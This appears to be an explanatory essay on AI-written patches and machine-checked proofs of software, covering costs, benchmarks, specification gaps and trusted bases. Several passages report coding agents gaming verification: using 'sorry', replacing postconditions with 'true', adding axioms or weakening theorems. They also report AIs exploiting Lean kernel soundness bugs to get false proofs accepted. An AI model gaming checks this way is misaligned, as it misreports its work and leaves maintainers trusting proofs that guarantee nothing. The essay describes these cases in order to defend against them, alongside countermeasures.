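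In 41% of runs on 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a new exploit after the patch had stopped the original one. The researchers then tested the final patches with attacks that neither agent had seen. Of the attacks that the developers' official fix stopped, the system's patches stopped 84.7%, compared with 78.1% for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass, so about 30% fewer of these attacks still worked. Of the attacks that the official fix failed to stop, the system's patches stopped 62.5%, compared with 42.1% for the single-pass patches.

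Stronger checks therefore reduce the number of wrong patches, but so far a person still has to read the patches that pass. Suppose an agent as good as Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol sends a maintainer 100 patches for bugs like those in Shen and colleagues' study. If the maintainer only replays the PoV, 97 patches remain, which take 73 hours to read at 45 minutes each. If the stronger checks worked as well without reference patches, 59 would remain, which would take 44 hours. That is a one-time saving of about 40%, while the cost of generating patches may fall fivefold every year. To save much more, maintainers would have to merge patches without reading them. That would be safe only if audits had shown that very few of the patches that pass every check are wrong.

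## Machine-checked proofs of software and what they cost

A patch can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A proof covers those inputs too, so a maintainer could in principle accept a proved patch without reading it, as long as the proof establishes the right property. Researchers have proved programs correct for decades, but the labour cost so much that very few projects could pay for it. AI now does much of that labour.

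### From three lines of code to a proof

Suppose that the part of picread that copies captions, with the correct patch, comes down to three lines:

```
if length < 0 or length > 64: return error
copy length bytes from the file into caption
return ok
```

Proving a program correct takes four steps. Someone writes a specification, a tool derives the statements that must be true for the program to meet it, a person or an AI looks for proofs of those statements, and a checker examines the proofs.

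The specification starts with a precondition, which the code may assume. Here it is that `caption` has room for 64 bytes. The postcondition, which must hold when the code finishes, is that the code has not written outside `caption` or read past the end of the file's data, and that if it returned "ok", `caption` contains the same bytes as the file.

The tool then follows every path through the code and lists the statements that together imply the specification, known as verification conditions. If the first line returns an error, the code copies nothing, so memory is safe on that path. The other path reaches the copy only if the length $L$ passed the check. With $R$ for the number of bytes left in the file, the conditions for safe memory are

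$$\neg(L<0 \lor L>64) \Rightarrow 0 \le L \le 64 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg(L<0 \lor L>64) \Rightarrow L \le R.$$

The first condition, about writing, follows from elementary logic, since a number that is neither below 0 nor above 64 must be from 0 to 64. The incomplete patch, which refused only lengths above 64, would have produced $\neg(L>64) \Rightarrow 0 \le L \le 64$. That is false for $L=-1$, so no proof of it exists, and the maintainer would discover the mistake without having to think of −1.

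The second condition is about reading, and the three lines do not guarantee it. If a file declares a 50-byte caption but ends after 10 bytes, the code copies 40 bytes of unrelated memory. Another part of picread may already reject such files, so the author of the proof can add $L \le R$ to the precondition. The tool will then require a proof of it wherever picread calls this code. If no other part makes the check, that proof will fail and expose a second bug.

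Loops need one more idea. The website of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, illustrates it with a program that finds the whole-number square root of N:

```
r := 0;
while (r+1)*(r+1) <= N { r := r+1; }
```

The specification is that r² ≤ N < (r+1)². For N = 10, the program counts r up from 0 and stops at 3, because 4² is more than 10. The verifier can't try every N, so it needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here r² ≤ N is enough. It holds at the start, when r is 0, and it stays true because the program raises r only after checking that the new square is still at most N. When the loop stops, (r+1)² must be greater than N, which is the other half of the specification. Dafny can verify the program only after someone adds that invariant.

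Finding the right invariant is often the hard part of a proof. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reverses the digits of a number, turning 123 into 321. It takes digits off the end, so after one pass it has 12 left to reverse and 3 done. The main invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair of numbers always gives the expected answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant by itself and wrote a proof of about 150 lines in about two minutes.

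### Automated verifiers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, are automated verifiers. The programmer writes the specification and hints such as invariants next to the code. The tool passes the verification conditions to an SMT solver, a program that automatically searches for proofs of logical and arithmetic statements. For picread's first condition, the programmer would write no proof. When the solver fails, the code or the specification may be wrong, or a hint may be missing, and the programmer has to work out which.

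In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the author builds a proof through a series of commands, and after each one the assistant shows what remains to be proved. A small program called the kernel checks the complete proof step by step. A June 2026 talk on Lean's website explains the motive for this design. The speaker and Leonardo de Moura co-founded the nonprofit that develops Lean. De Moura had created Z3, the SMT solver that Dafny uses. Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but its proofs about whole programs broke after minor edits to the code.

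The tools also differ in how much code must be trusted. A Dafny result is only as reliable as the large solver it depends on. Lean's kernel is small enough that several programmers have written independent versions of it, and a disagreement between two versions would reveal a bug in one of them. Serbanuta and colleagues add that anyone with the file can recheck a Lean proof, whereas nobody can recheck a Verus result outside Verus. But proof assistants usually require much more writing.

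### Why a false proof gets rejected

If a proof takes 20 steps and each step has 100 plausible commands, the author is searching among 10⁴⁰ possible sequences and needs experience or very good guesses. To check the finished proof, the kernel only has to check the 20 steps, regardless of why the author chose them.

Mistakes by an AI therefore do much less harm in a proof than in a patch. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight real systems written in Rust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 3% of them on its first attempt but 81% after running Verus and revising its work, and nobody had to read the failed attempts. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, counts proof writing among the best uses of language models for this reason, and expects them to bring verification into ordinary software engineering.

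Automatic rejection works only if the AI cannot change what it has to prove. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways an AI can cheat, such as using a command that makes the checker accept a statement without proof (`sorry` in Lean, for example) or replacing the postcondition with "true". In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), coding agents added the fact they needed as an axiom or weakened the theorem until it was easy to prove.

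A machine can catch these tricks too. Serbanuta and colleagues accepted a proof only if the theorem was byte-for-byte identical to the one their software had generated and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. They then rechecked every accepted proof from scratch in a clean copy.

### What verification cost before AI

The best-known cost estimate is for seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and hardware for everything else. According to Kleppmann, it had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof, or half a person-day and 23 lines of proof for every line of C. At $100 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, the labor would cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of C.

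Hardly anyone could do such work at any price. Kleppmann's self-described wild guess is that a few hundred people in the world know how.

Other projects had similar ratios of proof to code. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code. The C compiler CompCert took less work, about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Such counts are rough. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) puts seL4 at over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C.

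### How quickly AI has learned to write proofs

In 2024 the best AI models could add the missing hints to about two-thirds of the small programs in DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny code. AI has since completely solved several newer, harder benchmarks.

| Date | Benchmark | What the AI had to write | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | DafnyBench (Dafny) | Hints for existing programs | 68% | Bursuc and colleagues |
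| September 2025 | DafnyBench (Dafny) | The same | 89% | Bursuc and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Vericoding (Dafny, Verus, Lean) | Program and proof | 82%, 44%, 27% | Bursuc and colleagues |
| December 2025 | VeruSAGE-Bench (Verus) | Proofs for parts of real systems | 94% | Yang and colleagues |
| May 2026 | VeriContest (Verus) | Proofs for contest programs, in one attempt | 14% | Serbanuta and colleagues |
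| October 2026 | VeriContest (in Lean) | The same, with many attempts | 100% | Serbanuta and colleagues |
| October 2026 | VERINA (Lean) | Proofs for small programs | 100% | Yao and colleagues |
| October 2026 | Vero (Lean) | Proofs across whole code repositories | 60.5% | Yao and colleagues |

The Vericoding row counts a task as solved if any of nine models solved it; the best single model solved 68%, 31% and 18%. Bursuc and colleagues describe the progress on DafnyBench as a rise from 68% to 96%, but the 96% pools several models while the 68% belongs to one. For DafnyBench, the table gives the best single model's score, 89%.

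The jump on VeriContest mostly reflects retries and a newer model. In May, each model had one attempt per problem. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues let agents submit up to 40 times and run Lean freely between submissions. They also tried Opus 5.5 on the original Verus version of the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. It may have seen the published Verus proofs during training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before the experiment.

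The rise on *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 small tasks, also slightly overstates progress. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models that had to write both the program and the proof, and together the models solved 25%. Yao and colleagues supplied the programs. This difference probably explains little of the rise, because Bursuc and colleagues found that models wrote the programs easily and struggled with the proofs.

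VeruSAGE-Bench is the most informative test of real software. Its tasks average 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in the earlier Verus benchmarks. With general coding agents, OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) solved 17% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August) solved 50%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (November) solved 94%. Opus 4.5 also solved 93% of the tasks from an operating system whose code was not public when the model's training data ended, so memory does not explain the result. Models also completed 33 proofs that human experts had not yet finished in an operating system project.

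In about half of these tasks, the original developers had already helped by dividing the proof into lemmas, smaller theorems that the main proof uses. Opus 4.5 solved 92% of those tasks when it could see the lemma statements and 87% when it could not. On the hardest project, a controller for Kubernetes, it solved only 41% without seeing them.

Specialised software matters more for whole repositories than for single functions. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, given entire lemmas to prove, got better results than purpose-built proof systems. Yang and colleagues found that their custom agent helped weaker models but lowered Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 81% to 67%. On Vero's 43 repository tasks, however, ordinary coding agents solved at most three, while Yao and colleagues' system solved 26. That system records which lemmas depend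 on which, proves shared facts once, and, when an attempt fails, discards only the work that depended on it.

A verified program can still be too slow to use. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming tasks, but 44 of the 52 exceeded the time limit after conversion to Python. The specifications required correct answers but didn't cover running time. A specification can also include bounds on running time, and an AI has proved such bounds for a standard data structure, but this makes the proof longer.

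### The price of one proof

In December 2025, Opus 4.5 cost $13.65 per VeruSAGE task. The original developers had written an average of 54 lines of proof per task. Without the lemmas, the cost rose to $52, and on the Kubernetes controller it was $96. One attempt on the controller cost more than $500 and failed.

By October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues had paid $1,792 for proofs of all 1,325 theorems about VeriContest's 1,007 programs, an average of $1.35 each. The median proof took 3.4 minutes, and the slowest took just over an hour. They then had a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, try every theorem first, and used Opus 5.5 only where Luna failed. The recorded cost fell to $643, or 48 cents per proof, but this excludes some Luna sessions whose cost wasn't recorded.

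| Date | AI system | Task | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Part of a real system, lemmas supplied | $13.65 |
| December 2025 | Opus 4.5 | The same, without lemmas | $52 |
| March 2026 | LemmaNet | One verification condition | $0.48 to $1.20 |
| October 2026 | CoCo-Prover with GPT-5.6-Terra | Small program (VERINA) | $1.30 |
| October 2026 | CoCo-Prover with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same | $0.42 |
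| October 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Theorem about a contest program | $1.35 |
| October 2026 | Luna, then Opus 5.5 | The same | $0.48 |

CoCo-Prover is Yao and colleagues' system, and the costs for LemmaNet come from *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026). The table shows that the price of the same work can differ threefold depending on the model. It is not evidence that prices fell tenfold between December and October, because contest programs are much easier to verify than operating systems.

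Small models are also improving quickly. Serbanuta and colleagues gave several models ten theorems of varying difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, proved none. The later Haiku 5.5 proved all ten for 48 cents each, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so for about 40 cents each.

The French company Mistral AI offers the clearest evidence of how the price of a fixed level of ability has changed. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026) introduced an open model specialised in Lean in March and tested it on real changes to a project that is formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6 on the whole test for $1,650. Leanstral scored 21.9 for $18, and 31.9 for $290 with 16 attempts. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports that the next version scored 43.2 in July at a seventh of Opus's cost. The cost of scoring at least as well as Opus therefore fell from $1,650 to about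 $240 in less than four months.

Mistral also reports that Leanstral 1.5 cost about $4 per problem on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university-level competition problems in mathematics. It puts the Aleph prover at $54 to $68 and ByteDance's Seed-Prover at an estimated $300 or more. But Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of the problems (87%), while *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aleph solved 99.4%. The last few problems are probably the most expensive, so the prices for Leanstral 1.5 and Aleph are not directly comparable.

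### Proofs of larger programs

The most ambitious results cover complete pieces of software. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean in early 2026. The AI then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any data within the size limit. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory bug later found in the Lean software that runs the program, which is outside the compression code that the theorem covers.

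In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura reports that ten AI agents built a small programming language in one weekend, along with 52 theorems about it. He wrote none of the roughly 7,400 lines of Lean. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes using Claude Code to prove one stage of a compiler correct in about 6,000 lines of Rocq. A comparable proof took human experts several months and 4,200 lines.

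The June Lean talk gives better figures for human time in one case. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of data at the same time. With Claude's help, the work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. The estimate without AI was five to six months, about four to five times as long. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, while Sergey devised the new proof strategies. His reasoning about function calls took two days.

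Mistral used proofs to search for bugs as well. Its system translated code from 57 Rust repositories into Lean and had Leanstral 1.5 guess what each function was supposed to do. The model then made four attempts to prove that the function did this. If all four failed, it tried to prove the opposite. The system flagged 47 violated properties. Eleven were real bugs, five of them new. One bug was in a decoder that failed on the largest 64-bit number because it tried to add 1 to that number. In most of the other cases, the model had presumably guessed the function's purpose wrongly. A proof can't detect that mistake, because it shows only whether code has a property, not whether the code was meant to have it.

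### When the proof machinery slows down

Longer programs can overload the proof assistant, no matter how good the AI is. According to the Lean talk, generating verification conditions, the second step in the picread example, has not scaled so far in proof assistants. Adam Chlipala's research group had documented the problem in Rocq, and Lean had it too.

Andres Erbsen, who works on formal verification at Google, reduced the problem to a small challenge. A program reads a number into the variable b and copies it to a. It then repeats two instructions n times:

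```
a := a + a
a := a - b
```

If the number is 7, a becomes 14 and then 7 again. The task is to prove that a ends up equal to the number the program read and that the rest of memory is unchanged. A person sees this at once for any n. Lean's usual machinery works through the instructions one at a time, and the time it needs grows faster than the length of the program. For example, if the time for each instruction were proportional to the number of instructions before it, a program ten times as long would take about a hundred times as long to verify.

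Lean's developers responded with SymM, a new framework that avoids repeating work from one instruction to the next. On Erbsen's challenge, the time now grows in proportion to n, up to at least n = 1,000. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier that runs inside Lean, used to be about three times slower than Dafny. In preliminary results with SymM, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three.

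According to the talk, software as large as the messaging app Signal would otherwise take too long to verify. Signal Shot, a joint project of Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers, is trying to verify Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it.

### The comparison with mathematics

In mathematics, AI has produced machine-checked proofs of conjectures that experts had failed to prove for years. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many optimisation problems, along with a version for Lean. In November an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote that this proof also has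 a Lean certificate.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists further examples. Once Lean's kernel has accepted a proof, people don't even need to follow the argument. In a project that the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in 2020, a team used Lean to verify and simplify one of his proofs without fully understanding it. A maintainer could accept a proved patch in the same way.

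Software differs from mathematics mainly in how many things need proving. A famous conjecture is a single statement that many experts have read, and it needs proving only once. A program needs a proof for each of its verification conditions, and many of these change when the code does. Yao and colleagues add that a mathematical theorem uses terms from an existing library, whereas a theorem about a program uses definitions the program introduces. An AI therefore has fewer similar proofs to learn from.

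Xu and colleagues cite an average cost of $975 for proving one research-level mathematical problem with the agent Archon. Each VeriContest theorem cost about a dollar, but a real system would need tens of thousands of such theorems.

### The cost per verified line

Xu and colleagues estimated what seL4's proof would cost at AI prices. The proof contains about 70,000 goals (statements to prove) for roughly 10,000 lines of C, or about seven per line. Over its history the project has contained about 140,000 different goals, because developers revised the code and the specification. Xu and colleagues priced each goal at $12.60, the average that another agent's makers had reported. The table shows the same calculation with the two prices from October 2026.

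| Price per goal | 70,000 goals | Per line of C | Per line, with all 140,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.60 | $882,000 | $88 | $176 |
| $1.35 | $94,500 | $9 | $19 |
| $0.48 | $33,600 | $3 | $7 |

The original proof cost about $400 per line, using the same count of 10,000 lines. The two lower prices are probably too optimistic for seL4, because they come from contest programs. Experts had also already divided the seL4 proof into manageable goals. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the cost per task rose almost fourfold when nobody supplied the lemmas, and the same increase would raise $9 per line to about $36.

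Human labour adds to the fees. Sergey's 27 working days, at $800 a day, cost $21,600, or about 55 cents per line of proof. If a program needs 23 lines of proof per line of code, as seL4 did, that is about $13 per line of code. The total today is between $16 and $50 per line, or roughly 4% to 12% of seL4's original cost. This estimate is rough because it combines one person's labour on one project with fees from another kind of program.

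Writing unverified code is far cheaper. According to de Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Anthropic used AI agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler for under $20,000, or less than 20 cents per line. Nobody has proved the compiler correct. At the prices above, a verified line costs at least 80 times as much as an unverified one.

Verifying a library like picread, with perhaps 5,000 lines, would cost $80,000 to $250,000, more than most volunteer projects can afford. Once the proof exists, though, a patch requires new proofs only for the functions it affects. Even Yang and colleagues' December 2025 prices, $13.65 with lemmas and $52 without, were below the $73 it cost to have a person check a plausible patch in the AIxCC audit. They nevertheless doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars every time they edit a function.

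Model fees for proofs should fall about as fast as fees for writing code, because the same models do both. If they fall fivefold in a year and the human time per line stays the same, the total cost will drop from $16–50 per line to $14–20. Human labour will account for $13 of that, so the cost per verified line can fall much further only if each proof takes less human work.

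## What a proof leaves unchecked

Even if proofs took no effort, someone would still have to decide what to prove. A proof checker confirms that a program meets its specification, and it will accept a useless program if the specification allows one.

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. A programmer might require only that the output be in order, so that $out[i] \le out[j]$ for any two positions $i<j$. A function that returns an empty list for every input meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The programmer forgot to say that the items must stay the same. Requiring the same set of values is still too weak, since the function could then turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. A complete specification counts how often each value $v$ occurs:

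$$\forall i<j:\; out[i]\le out[j] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall v:\; \mathrm{count}(v, out)=\mathrm{count}(v, in).$$

If the list contains customers sorted by surname, the specification also leaves open whether two customers called Smith keep their original order. Another part of the program that relies on that order can fail even though the sorting function has a valid proof.

Experts make such mistakes too. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services.

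### Proofs that cover one way of using a library

The largest recent project, OSS-Verify, reused open-source libraries' existing fuzz harnesses instead of writing specifications by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 of these libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

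In *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), software compiles the library, the harness and the sanitizer checks into one program, then generates the theorem that this program does not crash on any input smaller than 64 MB. Claude writes the proof in Rocq. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, which nobody needs to read. The work covered 239 harnesses and exposed hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

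Each theorem covers only what its harness does. To illustrate this, Lim and colleagues built a small library that opens a file, returns its contents in pieces and closes it. Each read should stop at the end of the file, but the code compares the requested length with the size of the whole file instead of the number of bytes left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the second read copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. The harness reads only once, so OSS-Verify can prove the harness safe for every input even though the library still has the bug.

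In 29 real libraries, the harnesses OSS-Verify used called 22.1% of the available functions on average, and 6.5% in cJSON. Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which treats its input as a list of instructions such as "open", "read 40 bytes" and "read again". It skips any instruction that breaks the library's rules, such as reading a closed file. A proof for all inputs would then cover every program that uses the library properly.

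AI agents wrote these harnesses from the code and documentation, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The new harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average, and fuzzing with them has already exposed new bugs. Proving them is harder, because the proof must hold for call sequences of any length, so Lim and colleagues have published them as open challenges. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each offers more than 2,000 functions, and people could not properly review a harness that covered them all.

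### Models that differ from the code

Many proofs are about a model of a program, written in the proof tool's language, rather than the program itself. If an AI writes the model from the code, the model may not match what the code does.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from SysMoBench, a benchmark for such models. When asked to model how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement, Claude returned essentially the textbook description from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes that the real code overwrites. Across the strongest AI models, the descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

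Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, recommend translating code into the model mechanically, by fixed rules. Correcting a wrong rule then repairs every translation that used it. An easier safeguard is to run the model and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results.

For systems that run on many machines, engineers can record what the real software does and check that the model permits each recorded run. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes using this method, called trace validation, on AI-assisted models of the Raft libraries from etcd and HashiCorp. Both methods can show that a model is wrong, but like other tests, they can't prove it right.

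OSS-Verify avoids the problem by proving theorems about the compiled program. It still needs a model of the processor and the operating system, and it uses RISC-V, a simpler processor design than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. In October 2026 the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof for one complete x86 program. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is harder to model.

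### The trusted base

Every proof rests on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. For OSS-Verify, Lim and colleagues list the theorem and harness, the models of RISC-V and Linux, the Rocq checker, and the computer it runs on. The C compiler is not on the list because the proof is about the compiler's output. The developers of seL4 also extended their proof to the compiled kernel, so they no longer have to trust the compiler. Their confidentiality proof still excludes timing channels, which let an attacker learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

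Testing verified software is a good way to find faults in the trusted base. Three such tests found the same pattern.

| Verified software | Test | Faults in the verified part | Faults elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a C compiler | Random C programs from the tool Csmith | None | Some in CompCert's unverified parts; 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, which are unverified compilers |
| lean-zip, a compression library | 105 million fuzzing runs | No memory errors | A memory overflow in Lean's runtime and a crash in the archive parser |
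| Keel, a checker for safety certificates | 64 million altered certificates | None | Five bugs in an unverified checker for the same certificates |

The CompCert counts come from *QED at Large* (2020). *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) examined the bugs found in the compiler. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the unverified last stage, which prints the machine instructions.

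*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent attacked the lean-zip library without knowing that anyone had verified it. The Lean runtime adds 24 to the number of bytes a program requests. If the program requests nearly the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to about 23, so the runtime reserves a tiny block and then reads far more data into it. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this. Another file of the same size gives the size of its contents as billions of gigabytes, which makes the archive parser, about which nothing had been proved, run out of memory and crash.

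*Keel* (2026) concerns programs that users load into the Linux kernel along with a certificate of their safety. A 180-byte certificate made the unverified checker read through an invalid pointer, which would be a serious fault in the kernel. Fuzzing the verified checker tested an assumption that its proof leaves unchecked, that the compiled C code behaves as the proof's model of C predicts.

The proof checker can also be wrong. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to find a bug that let a malicious program trick Lean's kernel into accepting any theorem. Three days after the fix came out, someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a second kernel bug. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses that second bug to prove that 0 = 1 without any added axioms.

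The false disproof also passed Nanoda, an independently written checker. Comparing several checkers exposes a bug only if at least one of them rejects the false proof. Lean's developers fixed the second bug within a day of its diagnosis, but de Moura expects more bugs, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

The 2022 CompCert study considered it unlikely that anyone would hit a checker bug by accident and believe a false theorem. This is less reassuring when an AI agent is rewarded for getting a proof accepted, since it may look for such bugs on purpose. Both bugs required malicious code to run in the same process as the kernel, so the main defence is to check a finished proof separately from the code that produced it. Lean's release notes recommend a tool called comparator for this and state that the first bug did not affect it.

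### Assumptions that make a proof empty

An AI can get a valid proof of a false claim by adding an assumption that is never true. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example from the FaithformBench paper, in which researchers gave an AI the incorrect step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct answer is 45) to write in Lean. The AI declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will accept a proof that 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

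Automatic checks for unfinished proofs, new axioms and altered theorems don't catch this error, because the false assumption is part of the theorem.

The remedy is to require an example that meets all the assumptions. For picread's precondition, one real image with a caption is enough. An assumption that only a few inputs satisfy is harder to catch, because an example exists even though the proof covers almost nothing.

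### Specifications written by AI

AI writes specifications less reliably than it proves them. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Of its translations, 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful, so about a third of those that compiled meant something else. In another study they cite, AI-written specifications for Rust programs omitted assumptions, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of those failures.

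As an illustration, if both results applied to the same 1,000 compiled specifications, about 324 would be unfaithful, and the judge would miss 81 of them. Even if the judge rejected no faithful specifications, 81 of the 757 it accepted, or about 11%, would be unfaithful. Proofs that code meets those 81 specifications could still be valid.

Running examples is a better way to test a specification. For the sorting function, a tester can take the input 3, 1, 2 and see which outputs the specification accepts:

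| Output | "In order" only | "In order" and same counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Empty list | Accepts (wrongly) | Rejects |
| 1, 2, 4 | Accepts (wrongly) | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 2 | Rejects | Rejects |

In property-based testing, a computer generates thousands of test cases. Proofs and Intuitions (2026) reports that this method found 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code to be too weak. Some of the high scores on these benchmarks may therefore count proofs of specifications that a wrong program could also satisfy. The method needs a person or another program to determine which outputs are right, so it works better for sorting than for a website's permissions.

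An imperfect specification can still help find bugs, because when a proof fails, running the program on a suspicious input can often show whether the code or the specification is wrong. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents wrote both the specifications and the proofs for three codebases, producing over 1,200 theorems and finding real bugs in a drone autopilot.

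The bugs are easy to confirm, but the 1,200 theorems are harder to evaluate. Each is only as useful as the statement it proves, and someone would have to read every statement to judge that.

### Which bugs share one specification

Some specifications work for almost any program, and others have to be written for each one.

| Kind of bug | What the specification must contain | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
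| Memory errors and crashes | No run causes one | The same sentence for every program |
| Faulty translation of a program | The new version gives the same results as the old | Software, from the old code |
| Faulty compression or file saving | Decoding returns the original data | One short rule for many programs |
| Wrong results | The right result for every input | Someone who knows the function's purpose |
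| Permission errors | Who may do what | The people who run the service |

The first row, memory errors, matters most for old code. A Strange Attractor attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to them, though the share is probably much lower for web applications. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, volunteers use several tools to rule out errors such as reads outside a block of memory, and can apply the same definition of an error to every function. But each library also needs its own preconditions, or rules about how other programs may call it, as the double read shows.

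The second row is useful for patches because the old program already defines most of what the patched one must do. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that generates such a specification for programs translated from Rocq to Lean. A maintainer could apply the same idea to picread by writing a specification only for images with bad captions. This approach would fail for bugs like the one in mruby, where a correct fix also changes results on inputs that never crashed.

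Logic bugs make up most of the last two rows. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes them as conflicts with a program's implicit rules. Of the four ways it tested to find them with language models, the simplest worked best. A model can therefore look for logic bugs without a written specification, but proving that none remain still requires one.

Some failures involve no mistake in the code. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes how the cryptocurrency service KelpDAO lost $292 million after attackers compromised an outside verifier, which then signed a forged message. A proof could help only if its specification allowed for the verifier to fail.

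### Whether verification will spread

Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that most companies avoid proofs because bugs cost them less than verification would. He expects AI to reverse this by making proofs cheap, which would leave culture as the main obstacle. He accepts that writing specifications will become the hard part, but says it is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks the first half of this prediction has come true, citing a billion lines of Rocq that Claude wrote for one project. But he wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". When proofs took years, an expert's reputation depended on proving something worthwhile, and other experts reviewed the result. Neither safeguard works well when AI can produce a thousand times as many proofs.

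Recent disputes support him. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification and, by Symbolic Software's account, accused its critics of bad faith. In May, a bug appeared in SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) explained that the much-publicised Lean proofs covered only certain parts of the system.

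Another objection is that many organisations have never decided precisely what their software should do. A Strange Attractor gives the example of old government and banking systems written in COBOL, whose original developers may have left long ago. Although AI can write down a rule, it can't settle what an organisation wants if its staff disagree or have never thought about it.

Runtime Verification answers that writing a specification forces people to make these decisions before an attacker exploits the gap. The company sells this work, but the sorting function example supports its point, since a programmer who writes the rule for equal surnames has to decide how to order them. The objection is also much weaker for memory errors, because an organisation can decide it wants none without agreeing on anything else.

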